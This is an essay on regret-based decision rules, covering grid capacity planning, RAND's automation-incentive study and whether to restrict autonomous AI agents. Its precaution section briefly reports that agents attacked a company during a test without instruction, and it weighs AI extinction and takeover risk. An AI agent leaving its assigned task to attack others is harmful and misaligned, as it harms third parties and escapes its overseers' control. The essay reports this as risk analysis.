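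The crash programme changes the decision whenever its early payoff is above 65 and the funder doesn't choose the programme itself, even if its late payoff is −500. An advocate of urgent work could therefore win the grant by exaggerating the early payoff of a plan that nobody would adopt. Anderson and Zachary prove that, for any option that is strictly the best in at least one scenario, someone can design a decoy that makes it win. An advocate of patient work could reply with a decoy that has a payoff of 0 early and 100 late. With all four strategies available, the largest regret is 55 for patient work and 65 for urgent work, so patient work wins again.

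Companies that compete for grid contracts could have a financial reason to do this. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, the planner approves projects X and Y when they are the only candidates. When project Z is added, the planner approves only Y, so X loses its approval because of a project that the planner also rejects.

### Adding a more extreme future

The funder can also change the result by adding a new scenario while keeping the same options. For example, AI might come very early, in which case urgent work would yield 50 and patient work only 5.

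| Strategy | Regret if very early | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent work | 0 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| Patient work | 45 | 30 | 0 | 45 |

Minimax regret again favors urgent work. This does not violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, because adding a new future gives the funder information about how the existing strategies could turn out. But the very early future counts fully however unlikely it is, so a funder who gives it a 1% chance gets the same answer as one who gives it 50%.

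Duplicating a scenario doesn't change which option minimax regret chooses. If an analyst splits early arrival into two futures with identical payoffs, the regrets stay the same and minimax regret still chooses patient work. An equally weighted average would switch to urgent work, by about 52 to 43, because early arrival now counts twice. Milnor included insensitivity to duplicates among his properties, and equal weighting lacks it. A planner who uses minimax regret can therefore ignore how finely the analysts divide the futures, but has to pay close attention to the range those futures cover.

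### The defence that regret should depend on the menu

NESO's review defends the rule by arguing that an option is relevant if it is the best in some scenario. If the crash programme could deliver 85, a funder who chose patient work and got 30 would have missed out on 55, rather than the 30 they would have missed out on without that option. An option that is best in no scenario doesn't change the regret of choosing any other. Anderson and Zachary also mention the economist Jörg Stoye, who derived minimax regret from eight axioms, including weaker versions of independence. The rule therefore follows consistent principles even though it fails Chernoff's test.

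This defence works best when planners will have to answer for their decisions later, since a regulator may well compare what they did with the best they could have done. But customers pay for the network, not for the operator's regret. In the funder's case, urgent work is 30 units better than patient work if AI comes early and 35 worse if it comes late, whether or not anyone has proposed a crash programme. The proposal might contain evidence that near-term protections are more valuable than the funder had thought, but then the funder should raise the payoff for urgent work too.

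Planners can't avoid the problem by combining the regrets differently. Anderson and Zachary show that with at least three options, any rule that minimises a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets and satisfies independence is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. Changing the crash programme's early payoff can raise the early regret of urgent and patient work equally, and independence requires the ranking of those two to stay the same after any such change. The rule can then depend only on the differences between their regrets, with a fixed weight for each future, and those weights act as probabilities. Planners who require independence must therefore either use expected value or stop using regret.

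### Finding the probabilities behind a choice

After the review, the operator started calculating the probabilities that would justify its recommendations. In its example, one option has a net benefit of 2 in scenario A and 4 in scenario B, while the other has 5 and 3. Least worst regret favours the second option, as does expected value if scenario A has at least a 25% chance. A committee of the operator's staff then reviews marginal cases, with Ofgem observing. The committee can reject a recommendation that makes sense only if one scenario is given an implausibly high probability.

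If the funder can choose only between patient and urgent work, patient work has the higher expected value when the chance of early arrival is below 54%, and urgent work does above that. Once the crash programme is added as an option, urgent work is the best of the three only between about 54% and 58%, because the crash programme is better above 58%. The rule has therefore recommended a strategy that has the highest expected value only in a narrow range of beliefs. A funder who saw that range would probably ignore the recommendation.

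The operator simplifies the calculation by considering only the two scenarios that decide the result and comparing the options in pairs, but this can miss a worse problem. The table gives the costs, which are also the regrets, in another of Anderson and Zachary's examples.

| Option | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| y | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| z | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Minimax regret chooses x, whose largest regret is 4. Option x has a lower expected cost than z only if scenario A has a probability of at least 75%, and a lower expected cost than y only if that probability is at most a third. Each comparison seems reasonable by itself, but no single set of probabilities justifies choosing x. Planners should therefore look for probabilities under which the chosen option beats all its rivals at once, and treat it as a warning if there are none.

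### Reporting when the choice flips

The operator also uses a technique called least worst weighted regret to test how firm its recommendations are. It multiplies the regrets in each scenario by a weight, finds the option with the smallest maximum weighted regret, and repeats this for many combinations of weights. According to the 2021–22 method published by NESO, the operator developed the technique with the University of Melbourne, tried it in 2020–21, and then made it a permanent aid for discussing marginal projects.

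With two strategies and two futures, the weights work like probabilities. The funder's choice between urgent and patient work switches at a weight of 54% on early arrival, as it does under expected value. The weights no longer work this way when the crash programme is added as a third option. Weighted regret then favours urgent work for any weight between 39% and 74%, while expected value favours it only between 54% and 58%. A committee that read the weights as probabilities would think the recommendation was much firmer than it is. NESO encourages this reading in its 2025 method, which describes the weights as probabilities and states that ordinary least worst regret assumes the scenarios are equally likely.

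It is safer to report the flipping points in units that people can check. The funder could say that patient work wins unless there is a realistic option worth more than 65 if AI comes early, or a credible future in which urgent work is more than 35 units better. Advisers could then look for evidence on both points. National Grid's 2015 purchase passes this kind of test easily because every set of weights in Zachary's comparison gave a figure within 0.3 GW of the rule's figure.

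### Controlling the menu and the scenarios

Fixing the menu of options before anyone calculates regrets would stop advocates from adding decoys after seeing the results, but it wouldn't settle whether the crash programme belonged on the menu. The operator addresses this by including only options that someone could deliver. That rule would exclude the crudest decoys, but not a real project with an optimistic forecast.

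A fixed menu is also hard to maintain when decisions come in stages. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) raises the question of which menu a decision maker should use when looking back from a later stage. Suppose the funder picks urgent work while the crash programme is available, and the team behind the programme then disbands before the funder pays out the money. If the funder recalculates regret without the programme, it switches to patient work, even though neither remaining strategy has changed. Keeping the old menu would avoid the reversal, but the funder would then be measuring regret against an option it no longer has.

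Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring each option against the median option in each scenario instead of the best one, so that extreme payoffs have less influence. This may help with a long list of projects, but it makes matters worse for the funder. Adding a programme worth 40 in the early future and nothing in the late one would switch the choice to urgent work, even though that programme is worse than urgent work in both futures. Such a programme would have no effect under ordinary minimax regret.

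Planners need to screen scenarios for plausibility, because a single absurd one can decide the result. But they can only include a scenario or exclude it, and that choice can be hard, as it was with Gone Green. The operator had good reason to plan for a future that met the carbon target, but Ofgem was also right to worry about the cost of doing so if that future didn't happen.

A compromise is to group scenarios and restrict their relative probabilities. Planners could decide that an extreme scenario is no more likely than the core scenario it comes from, and then look for the smallest expected regret under the worst probabilities that this allows. In the journal version of their paper, Anderson and Zachary (2023) conclude that such structure can reduce the dependence on a few extremes. In the funder's case, suppose very early arrival is at most $k$ times as likely as early arrival. The worst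 expected regret of patient work is then

$$\frac{30 + 45k}{1 + k}$$

For urgent work it is still 35, so patient work wins if $k$ is below one half. The funder has to judge whether very early arrival is at least half as likely as early arrival, but doesn't need a probability for either. This question is much easier to put to a divided board than whether to include the scenario at all.

NESO may now move further away from least worst regret. It is adopting a single energy pathway for the near term, followed by a range of pathways for later years, and with only one near-term scenario there are no differences between scenarios for the rule to balance. NESO also expects to need investment ahead of demand, and a cautious rule may not suit that. A NESO project compared the alternatives using anonymised real data and recommended robust Bayesian analysis, in which planners assign probabilities to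 the scenarios and test the decision across a range of those probabilities.

This would bring back the arguments over probabilities that the operator had wanted to avoid, although less would depend on any one number.

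## RAND's test of 81 automation policies

In *Managing AI's Economic Future*, the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma (2025) used regret and other RDM measures to study what kinds of automation a government should encourage, a less tangible choice than National Grid's among 19 levels of generating capacity. He compared 81 packages of incentives and disincentives in thousands of simulated futures, looking for ones that would maintain or speed up economic growth while limiting wealth inequality. He considered the question urgent because competition between the United States and China could spread AI through the economy before policymakers had decided what they wanted from it.

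### Horizontal and vertical automation

Horizontal automation displaces human labour, and vertical automation improves processes that machines already carry out. In a warehouse where robots fetch shelves and people pack boxes, a packing robot would be horizontal automation and a faster shelf-fetching robot would be vertical.

Economists often study automation by dividing production into tasks and asking whether people or machines do each one. *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023) reviews this approach. When machines take over more tasks, costs fall and the economy becomes more productive, but the workers who used to do those tasks have fewer opportunities.

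A small task model, much simpler than one an economist would use for policy, shows why the two kinds of automation can affect workers so differently. Let $\beta$ be the share of tasks that machines do, $K$ the amount of capital, $A$ its productivity and $L$ the amount of labour. Output is

$$Y = \Big[\beta^{1/\varepsilon}(AK)^{(\varepsilon-1)/\varepsilon} + (1-\beta)^{1/\varepsilon}L^{(\varepsilon-1)/\varepsilon}\Big]^{\varepsilon/(\varepsilon-1)}$$

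Horizontal automation raises $\beta$ and vertical automation raises $A$. The elasticity $\varepsilon$ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Below 1, the tasks are complements, like fetching and packing, and a shortage of either holds up the whole business. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the formula reduces to

$$Y = \frac{1}{\beta^2/(AK) + (1-\beta)^2/L}$$

Suppose machines do half the tasks, with $AK = 2$ and $L = 1$, and competition leads employers to pay workers what their labour adds to output. The table sets starting output at 100.

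| Change | Output | Workers' share | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 67% | 67 |
| Vertical: machines become 50% more productive | 113 | 75% | 84 |
| Horizontal: machines do 60% of tasks | 110 | 47% | 52 |
| Both | 134 | 57% | 77 |

Each change alone raises output by a similar amount, but the vertical change raises workers' income by about a quarter, while the horizontal change cuts it by more than a fifth. Better machines make the remaining human work more valuable because that work now limits production.

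This depends on the tasks being complements. At $\varepsilon = 2$, the same vertical improvement raises workers' income by only 13% while output rises by 28%, so their share falls. Sytsma therefore had good reason to include the degree of complementarity between tasks among his uncertainties.

Work on the American tax system supports a similar distinction. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2020) and his co-authors found that firms tend to gain little productivity from the last tasks they automate but still displace workers, whereas putting more capital into tasks already automated raises demand for labour. When only partial reform was possible, they favoured reducing automation directly over raising taxes on capital, because a general capital tax would discourage both kinds of investment.

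Automation can also affect inequality through wealth. In the model in Moll, Rachel and Restrepo's *Uneven Growth* (2022), the long-run return on wealth exceeds the rate at which households discount the future by

$$r - \rho = p\,\sigma\,\alpha_{\text{net}}$$

Here $\alpha_{\text{net}}$ is capital's net share of income, $p$ is how often households suffer shocks that dissipate their wealth, and $\sigma$ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption. If $p\sigma$ is 0.1 and automation raises capital's share from 30% to 40%, the gap grows from 3 to 4 percentage points. Households that avoid the shocks then accumulate wealth faster, so a worker whose wage stays the same can fall further behind people who own capital.

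### Building and scoring the packages

Each of Sytsma's packages combines incentives or disincentives for the two kinds of automation. A government could, for example, strongly reward vertical automation and mildly discourage horizontal automation. Nine settings for each kind of automation would make 81 packages, as would three settings for each of four incentives.

Sytsma then varied the features of the economy that a government can't choose, including how fast automation proceeds, how much productivity improves and how far tasks complement one another. To calculate regret, an analyst has to run all 81 packages in each future and find the best one, so a thousand futures require 81,000 runs.

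He measured income and inequality by their compound annual growth rates. If income rises from $Y_0$ to $Y_T$ over $T$ years, its growth rate is

$$g = \left(\frac{Y_T}{Y_0}\right)^{1/T} - 1$$

An economy that grows by half in 20 years grows at a rate of about 2% a year. Because income and inequality have separate rates, the analyst doesn't have to decide how much extra growth would compensate for a more unequal society, and policymakers can set a target for each.

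Sytsma also calculated each package's regret and its robustness, which he defined as the probability of achieving the desired outcomes across the scenarios. This is a form of robust satisficing. With one target for income and another for inequality, a package's robustness would be the share of sampled futures in which it meets both.

Regret and robustness can rank packages differently. A package that misses its growth target by a tenth of a point in most futures scores badly on robustness but may have little regret.

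### What the best packages had in common

For every policy objective, the best-performing packages all included strong incentives for vertical automation. In the small model above, vertical automation was the only change that raised both output and workers' share of it.

The importance of this result depends partly on what the incentives cost. Better machines are free in the small model, so a government that could order them would always want more. A real subsidy takes money from other uses, and some of it goes to firms that would have improved their machines anyway. A strong incentive is worth recommending only if it still does better than a weak one after counting those costs.

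If the best packages all use the strongest incentive tested, an even stronger one may do better, so the comparison supports strong incentives without establishing how strong they should be. An analyst can check by testing stronger incentives until the results stop improving.

Sytsma found that several approaches could achieve moderate growth, but far fewer could meet higher targets. Transformative growth, enough to change which countries lead the world economy, required more specific technological conditions and policy choices, even when he accepted a faster rise in inequality.

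One possible reason appears in the small model. With people still doing half of all tasks and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, output can never exceed 150 on the table's scale, however good the machines become, because the work people do limits total output. Over 30 years that allows growth of at most about 1.4% a year. If machines do 60% of the tasks, the ceiling rises to about 234, and at 90% it is 3,750. A government that wants transformative growth in such an economy needs horizontal automation, which may bring losses for workers. When tasks substitute easily for one another, there is no such ceiling, so vertical automation might be enough.

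The packages that did well differed mainly in how they treated horizontal automation. Comprehensive support strongly encourages both horizontal and vertical automation, while targeted support favours vertical automation and moderates the spread of machines into new tasks. Sytsma found that the better choice depends on how hard it is to automate new tasks and how quickly automation spreads through the economy without government help. He looked for the values at which the better policy changes, much as scenario discovery identified the flows at which plans for the Colorado River failed.

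When new tasks are hard to automate, it isn't obvious whether a government should subsidize automation more or less. Firms may need a subsidy before they try, or the subsidy may be wasted on projects that barely work. A simulation can calculate the net effect under each set of assumptions, but a policymaker still has to know which assumptions are closest to the truth.

Experts disagree about both conditions. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, Acemoglu argues that work such as diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers is hard to automate because success is hard to verify, which limits AI's reach to about 5% of output even on optimistic assumptions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a "patient" group of experts who expect technical limits to hold back progress, and who expect adoption to be slow because systems are unreliable and firms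 are difficult to reorganise. Others expect much faster change. RAND's *Tax Policy Options to Promote Employment and Mitigate Federal Revenue Impacts* (2026) cites estimates that AI could displace 10 to 15% of labour hours over 10 to 15 years.

In RAND's *Managing AI's Economic Impacts* (2025), Sytsma suggests an asymmetric approach, with strong incentives for vertical automation and moderate constraints on horizontal automation. He recommends it particularly to governments that want to at least maintain historical growth while managing inequality. A government that cared only about transformative growth might reasonably choose comprehensive support instead.

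The results could also support an adaptive plan. A government could introduce the vertical incentives now and decide about horizontal automation later, using the two deciding conditions as signposts. However, the speed at which automation spreads without help would be hard to measure, because nobody can directly observe what firms that receive incentives would have done without them. The government would need a comparison, which it might get by introducing the incentives in some regions before others.

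### The probabilities hidden in the sample

Calling robustness a probability raises the question of where the probability comes from. If analysts draw futures from a distribution $q(s)$ and keep adding more of them, the score of package $a$ settles at

$$D(a) = \int \mathbf{1}\big[\,a \text{ meets the targets in } s\,\big]\; q(s)\, ds$$

Such a share is an expected value in which success counts as 1 and failure as 0, as Rosenhead and colleagues noted of their own measure. Here the probabilities come from $q$. Running thousands more futures estimates the share more precisely but does not help justify $q$.

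Sampling evenly across a range doesn't avoid the problem, because the result depends on the unit. Suppose the only uncertainty is the pace of automation, and each year machines take over between 0.5% and 8% of the tasks people still do. Of two imaginary packages, P meets its targets if the pace is above 2%, and Q meets them if it is below 3%. An analyst could just as well describe the pace by the average wait before machines take over a task, which is 12.5 years at the fastest pace and 200 years at the slowest.

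| What the analyst samples evenly | P succeeds | Q succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Annual pace | 80% | 33% |
| Doublings of the pace | 50% | 65% |
| Average wait in years | 20% | 89% |

Every row uses the same packages, targets and range, but an analyst who samples the annual pace would recommend P, and one who samples waiting times would recommend Q. Both could honestly claim to have treated all futures equally.

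The analyst also has to decide how the uncertainties are correlated. New tasks that are hard to automate will probably also be slow to spread, and the choice between comprehensive and targeted support depends on these two conditions. If an analyst samples them independently and divides each range in half, a quarter of the futures will combine difficult automation with rapid spread. Those futures may be nearly impossible, but they count as much as the rest.

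So robustness in this sense reintroduces a probability distribution. So do the averages and shares of simulations that *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) later used to compare AI tools with autonomous agents.

A ranking based on dominance holds for any weights on the futures. The finding about vertical incentives would be this strong if adding them to any package without them improved the result in every future. Their presence in all the best packages for every objective is weaker evidence, because changing the objective doesn't change the weights on the futures.

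Where the weights do matter, analysts can reweight the existing runs and report which weights would change the recommendation. Packages P and Q both succeed when the pace is between 2% and 3%, so those futures don't help to choose between them. P has the higher chance of success only if a pace above 3% is more likely than a pace below 2%. A divided committee could debate that one comparison without agreeing on a full probability distribution.

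Maximum regret doesn't depend on these weights, but it does depend on the most extreme futures, as in the British grid's capacity decision. Sytsma used both regret and robustness, which is a useful check because a package that does well on both is less likely to rank well just because of the weights or the extreme futures.

### What one economic model leaves out

Sytsma's futures vary the parameters of a single economic model, whereas the climate study by Rennels and colleagues also varied the model's structure. If Sytsma's model is wrong about how vertical automation affects wages or wealth, the same error is likely to appear in thousands of futures.

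Other models are available for comparison. *GATE* (2025) links investment in computing power and better algorithms to automation and growth, and users can change its parameters and policies in an online version. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by the AI developer Anthropic, includes unemployment, so workers who lose their jobs may not find others immediately. *Occupational Tasks, Automation* (2025) adds the accumulation of knowledge and the risk that an economy becomes locked into one technology. If strong vertical incentives also did well in these different models, the case for them would be considerably stronger. Researchers would first have to translate the 81 packages into each model's terms, and some models may not separate the two kinds of automation.

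Growth and inequality also don't capture the worst harms AI might cause. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) discusses rogue actors who use advanced AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, and autonomous agents that trigger international crises. The distinction between horizontal and vertical automation doesn't separate these dangers from safer uses. Software already searches computer code for security flaws, so a far more capable version would count as vertical automation, even if attackers could use it to break into power stations. A government that strongly subsidised all vertical automation would therefore subsidise that software too.

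An analyst could add futures in which such a disaster happens, but would then need to estimate how each package changes the chance of it. A model of tasks and wages provides no basis for that estimate. It would be more sensible to treat the asymmetric approach as advice about jobs and growth, and to regulate dangerous capabilities separately.

The same paper describes China's choices as one of the main influences on the risks American policymakers will face. Unlike the pace of automation, China's government can also respond to American policy. If the United States restrains horizontal automation, China might do the same, ignore it, or subsidise its own factories to win customers from American firms. In the last case, American workers could lose their jobs to automated competitors abroad, and the United States would gain little growth in return. Analysts could treat China's response as an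 uncertainty and test each policy package against several possible responses.

Domestic politics could undo a package as well. Firms invest in machines that last for years, so they will give less weight to an incentive they expect the next government to repeal. Louisiana's planners left political reversals out of their scenarios and then lost their largest project to one. Testing each package with a repeal after five years would show which ones still do some good.

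### Telling the two kinds of automation apart

To carry out the asymmetric approach, a tax office or regulator would have to decide which investments are vertical. The best-supported policy in Sytsma's study therefore depends on a measurement that governments don't yet have, and he recommends research into measures that distinguish the two kinds of investment at the firm or industry level. RAND's *The Future of AI Policy Is the Future of Competing Demands* (2025) reports that visibility into AI's effects on the labour market is limited. The benefits of vertical automation should appear as higher productivity, but *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025) explains that productivity is hard to measure.

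Many investments would also fit both categories. Suppose a bank replaces its automated telephone menu with an AI system that handles the menu's old functions and most of the calls that used to go to staff. The bank could truthfully describe this as an upgrade to an automated process and claim the subsidy. General-purpose AI makes such cases common, because improving a model at tasks it already does will often make it good enough for new ones.

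Governments can subsidise automation in general. China did so under Made in China 2025, an industrial programme whose subsidies varied by region and industry. *The Future of Labor* (2021), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, used that variation to estimate how readily automating firms replace workers with machines. Its preferred estimate is an elasticity of 3.8, which means that when machines become 1% cheaper relative to labour, these firms use about 3.8% more machinery per unit of labour. This suggests that a subsidy for better machines could lead the firms that receive it to employ fewer people for a given amount of machinery, even if its official purpose is vertical automation. However, the estimate doesn't measure the complementarity between tasks across a whole economy.

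Restraining horizontal automation in particular jobs may be easier. Sytsma suggests working through existing labour organisations, professional standards and taxes. A professional body could require a qualified person to approve certain decisions, and an inspector could check compliance without classifying the firm's software. Brookings, an American research institute, describes emerging state policies that require a human in the loop, and groups them with other "brakes" that give workers more time. Such rules can protect jobs that deserve it, but can also shield a well-organised profession from useful competition.

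RAND's 2026 tax paper avoids the classification problem by favouring reforms that target outcomes rather than specific technologies. One option is a progressive corporate tax on profit per employee. If a firm with 100 employees and \$10 million in profit replaced half its staff and kept the same profit, its profit per employee would double from \$100,000 to \$200,000 and it would pay a higher rate. But the rate would also rise if the firm kept everyone and doubled its profit by improving its machines, so the tax would discourage the vertical automation that Sytsma wants to encourage.

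Reducing the payroll taxes that employers pay, another of the paper's options, comes closer to the asymmetric approach. It makes people cheaper relative to machines in tasks where firms are choosing between them, without adding a new tax on improving existing machines. The lost revenue would be hard to replace, since payroll taxes and federal income tax on labour provide about two-thirds of what the US government collects.

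## Restricting AI to tools or allowing autonomous agents

Governments can use taxes and subsidies to influence which machines firms buy. They could go further and ban AI systems that work without human supervision. In October 2025, Sytsma published an estimate of how much such a ban would reduce growth. He compared two extreme worlds between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people do their work. In Agent World, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) can replace workers and researchers entirely and create more agents.

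### What autonomy adds to growth

Output in each world depends on capital $K$, technology $A$ and human workers $L_H$:

$$Y_{\text{tool}} = K^{\alpha}\,[A\,L_H]^{1-\alpha} \qquad Y_{\text{agent}} = K^{\alpha}\,[A\,(L_H + \omega L_{AI})]^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $L_{AI}$ is the number of agents, $\omega$ is the number of workers each agent can replace (between 1 and 10), and $\alpha$ is 0.35. With capital and technology unchanged, agents that can do as much work as all the human workers would raise output by about 57%. Agents also do research, which improves technology. Their number grows with the stock of computing hardware, and after a "takeoff" between 2026 and 2030 it can grow faster than the hardware.

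Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities.

| World | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tools | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agents | 5.8% | 4.6% |

Agents add an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth, with a median of 2.6, and by 2045 the average Agent World economy is about 3.6 times the size of the Tool World one. A few simulations with explosive growth pull that average up. The median gap of 2.6 points compounds to an economy only about two-thirds larger after 20 years. In about 2% of the simulations, tools do better than agents because the agents are inefficient and short of computing power.

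The results depend most on how much hardware it takes to run one agent. Sytsma varied this by a factor of 1,000 and described the range as highly speculative, so a different range could give quite different averages.

He then calculated how large Tool World's other benefits, such as safety, would have to be to make up for the lost growth. Counting only the years to 2045, they would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times annual GDP. The lower figure is for a very risk-averse planner, who gives less weight to the few simulations with enormous growth. If the growth gap continues after 2045, the range rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times annual GDP.

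For all of these figures, Sytsma assumed that developers have solved the safety problem, so that agents work reliably for people and never cause a disaster. He did this to measure the possible benefits, and he doesn't claim that a solution is guaranteed. He therefore estimated what a government would lose by restricting safe agents, but not what it would lose by allowing unsafe ones.

### The missing half of the regret table

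Let $G$ be the regret of restricting agents if they are safe, and $H$ the regret of allowing them if they are unsafe.

| Strategy | Regret if agents are safe | Regret if agents are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | $G$ | 0 |
| Allow | 0 | $H$ |

Minimax regret favours restriction whenever $H$ is larger than $G$, whether the chance of disaster is one in five or one in a million. Under expected value, the probability $p$ that agents are unsafe matters too. The expected regret is $(1-p)G$ for restricting and $pH$ for allowing, so a government should restrict if

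$$p > \frac{G}{G+H}$$

Suppose $G$ is 2, which is within Sytsma's range, and $H$ is 100, a loss equal to a century of today's output. The threshold is then $2/102$, or about 2%. The value of 100 is invented, and changing it changes the threshold a lot.

| Loss from unsafe agents (years of GDP) | Threshold if $G$ = 1.2 | If $G$ = 2.8 | If $G$ = 7.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 22% | 44% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 2.7% | 7.1% |
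| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Some people who work on AI put the danger well above 2%. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* describes a researcher who left Anthropic because he saw a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. Anthropic had recently raised its rating of the risk that its models would go out of control from "very low" to "low", but without a number, that rating can't be compared with 2%. The table needs the chance of a disaster that restricting agents would have prevented, so the researcher's figure doesn't quite fit either.

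With two strategies and two futures, minimax regret favours the same strategy as expected value with a 50% chance of disaster. A government that used minimax regret to avoid guessing the chance of disaster would therefore be acting as though it were 50%. This makes no difference if everyone involved puts the chance above 2%, since both rules then favour restriction. For someone who puts it at 0.1%, however, expected value favours allowing autonomous agents, while minimax regret still favours restriction.

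Agents may also never become capable enough to bring large gains or cause a disaster. Economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gave only a 14% chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid progress. If agents turn out weak, restricting or allowing them makes little difference, so the choice depends on how likely unsafe agents are compared with safe, powerful ones. If the total chance of powerful agents, safe or unsafe, is 14%, the threshold for unsafe ones falls to about 0.3%.

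### When the loss has no limit

If the disaster is human extinction, 100 years of GDP may be far too low a value for $H$. Sytsma remarks that preventing extinction could plausibly be worth an infinite amount. If $H$ is infinite, expected value favours restriction at any probability above zero.

The formula he used to represent risk aversion leads to the same place. It scores an outcome as

$$u(c) = \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

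where $c$ is the present value of output and $\gamma$ is the planner's aversion to risk (at $\gamma = 1$ the score is $\log c$). He tested five values of $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 10. At 0.5, a planner would still allow agents if they brought up to about a 10% chance of no output at all through 2045. At 1 or above, the score falls without limit as output approaches zero, so the planner would reject even the smallest chance. Sytsma could use the formula safely only because none of his simulations includes a catastrophe.

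The decision then depends on whether the table should include the catastrophic future. British grid planners had a similar argument about an extreme scenario, but the worst they risked by including it was paying for power lines nobody needed.

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who defends a version of the precautionary principle, would consider only "credible threats". That seems reasonable, but any cut-off for credibility works like a probability threshold. If a board excludes futures with less than a 1% chance, a member who estimates the chance of disaster at 0.5% will allow agents, while one who estimates it at 1.5% will restrict them.

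Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. On that principle, the cut-off should fall as $H$ rises. A board that set it at exactly $G/(G+H)$ would get the same answer from minimax regret as from expected value. The board would still have to decide whether the chance of disaster is above or below the cut-off, but it wouldn't need a more precise estimate.

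### The case for precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein set out an Anti-Catastrophe Principle in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005), using global warming as his example. He argued that when people face catastrophic risks and nobody can assign probabilities to them, regulators might do best to follow maximin and eliminate the worst case. His later paper *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* considers the same argument for AI, where it could justify strong precautions.

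Maximin is more cautious here than minimax regret because it ignores the growth a government gives up by restricting agents. If allowing agents would gain 20 when they are safe and lose 5 when they aren't, maximin would favour restriction, but minimax regret would favour allowing them.

Sunstein takes the limits of the argument from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin made sense when the probabilities are unknown or nearly so, the bad outcomes are unacceptable, and the chooser cares very little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. AI arguably meets the first two conditions, but the third is much harder to satisfy. Growing at 2% a year, the Tool World economy would still be almost 50% larger by 2045, and some people would be content with that. Others have more at stake. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026)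 that his father died of a disease that was cured only a few years later.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already requires states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even though scientists don't agree on its probability. They base this duty on the precautionary principle, which they treat as a general principle of international law, and on the right to life in human rights law. But a state could meet a duty to regulate without banning agents, so the argument doesn't directly imply Tool World.

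### Disasters on both sides

Sunstein is also one of the best-known critics of precaution. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, he argues that every option carries risks, so guarding against all of them would rule out every option, including doing nothing. In *Maximin*, he concludes that following the maximin rule would usually make people worse off. He makes an exception when the worst outcome is very bad and not improbable, but ordinary cost-benefit analysis may lead to the same choice in those cases.

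He also points out that supporters of maximin once applied it to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and that both examples now look badly out of date. People who thought those threats credible enough to base policy on may have given up large benefits for little protection.

AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) recommends regulating specific applications of generative AI rather than using one general set of rules. This is sensible for a medical chatbot, because a health regulator can list its likely harms. It's less convincing for agents that leave their assigned task. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to during a test.

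Expected value reasoning can justify much caution without a separate precautionary principle. In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik rejects rules that put the whole burden of proof on one side, but still thinks new and transformative technologies call for great care. A 2% threshold is consistent with that view.

The harder problem is that restriction may itself lead to catastrophe. Amodei warns that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers. Suppose a rival that builds agents first would gain lasting control over other countries, a loss of 80 on the same invented scale.

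| Strategy | Agents are safe | Agents are unsafe | Rival takes control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 2 | 0 | 80 |
| Allow | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Minimax regret still favours restriction, since 80 is less than 100, but revising the 80 to 120 would make it favour allowing agents. Nobody has good evidence for either number. Under expected value, a government that puts the chance of unsafe agents at 5% should restrict only if it puts the chance of the rival's takeover below about 4%. Both probabilities are small and disputed, but they are the right thing to debate.

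If a rival built the unsafe agents and the resulting disaster spread everywhere, a country that had restricted its own agents would suffer it too. Allowing agents would then cause no extra regret, because restricting them would not have prevented the disaster. The case for a national ban is therefore weaker than it appears in the two-future table, unless other countries join the ban.

### What a slower pace would change

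Neither table includes an option between a ban and full speed. In September 2026 Amodei proposed slowing, but not halting, the improvement of AI models. Under his proposal, outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and governments would try to coordinate worldwide. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are advanced enough for researchers to learn from.

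Sytsma estimated that bringing takeoff forward by a year is worth about 0.6 times annual GDP, though the figure ranged from 0.2 to 3.8 across the middle 90% of simulations. If delaying takeoff loses as much as advancing it by the same amount gains, a two-year delay would cost about 1.2 times annual GDP. His most risk-averse planner would lose as much from a permanent ban, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 0.6 is a median across simulations and the planner's figure adjusts for risk.

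In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' choices change the risk. The table can reflect this by splitting the unsafe future into one where two more years of safety work would be enough and one where they would not. The regrets below use 2 for the gain from safe agents, 1.2 for the delay and 100 for a disaster.

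| Strategy | Agents already safe | Two years' work makes them safe | Two years isn't enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict permanently | 2 | 0.8 | 0 |
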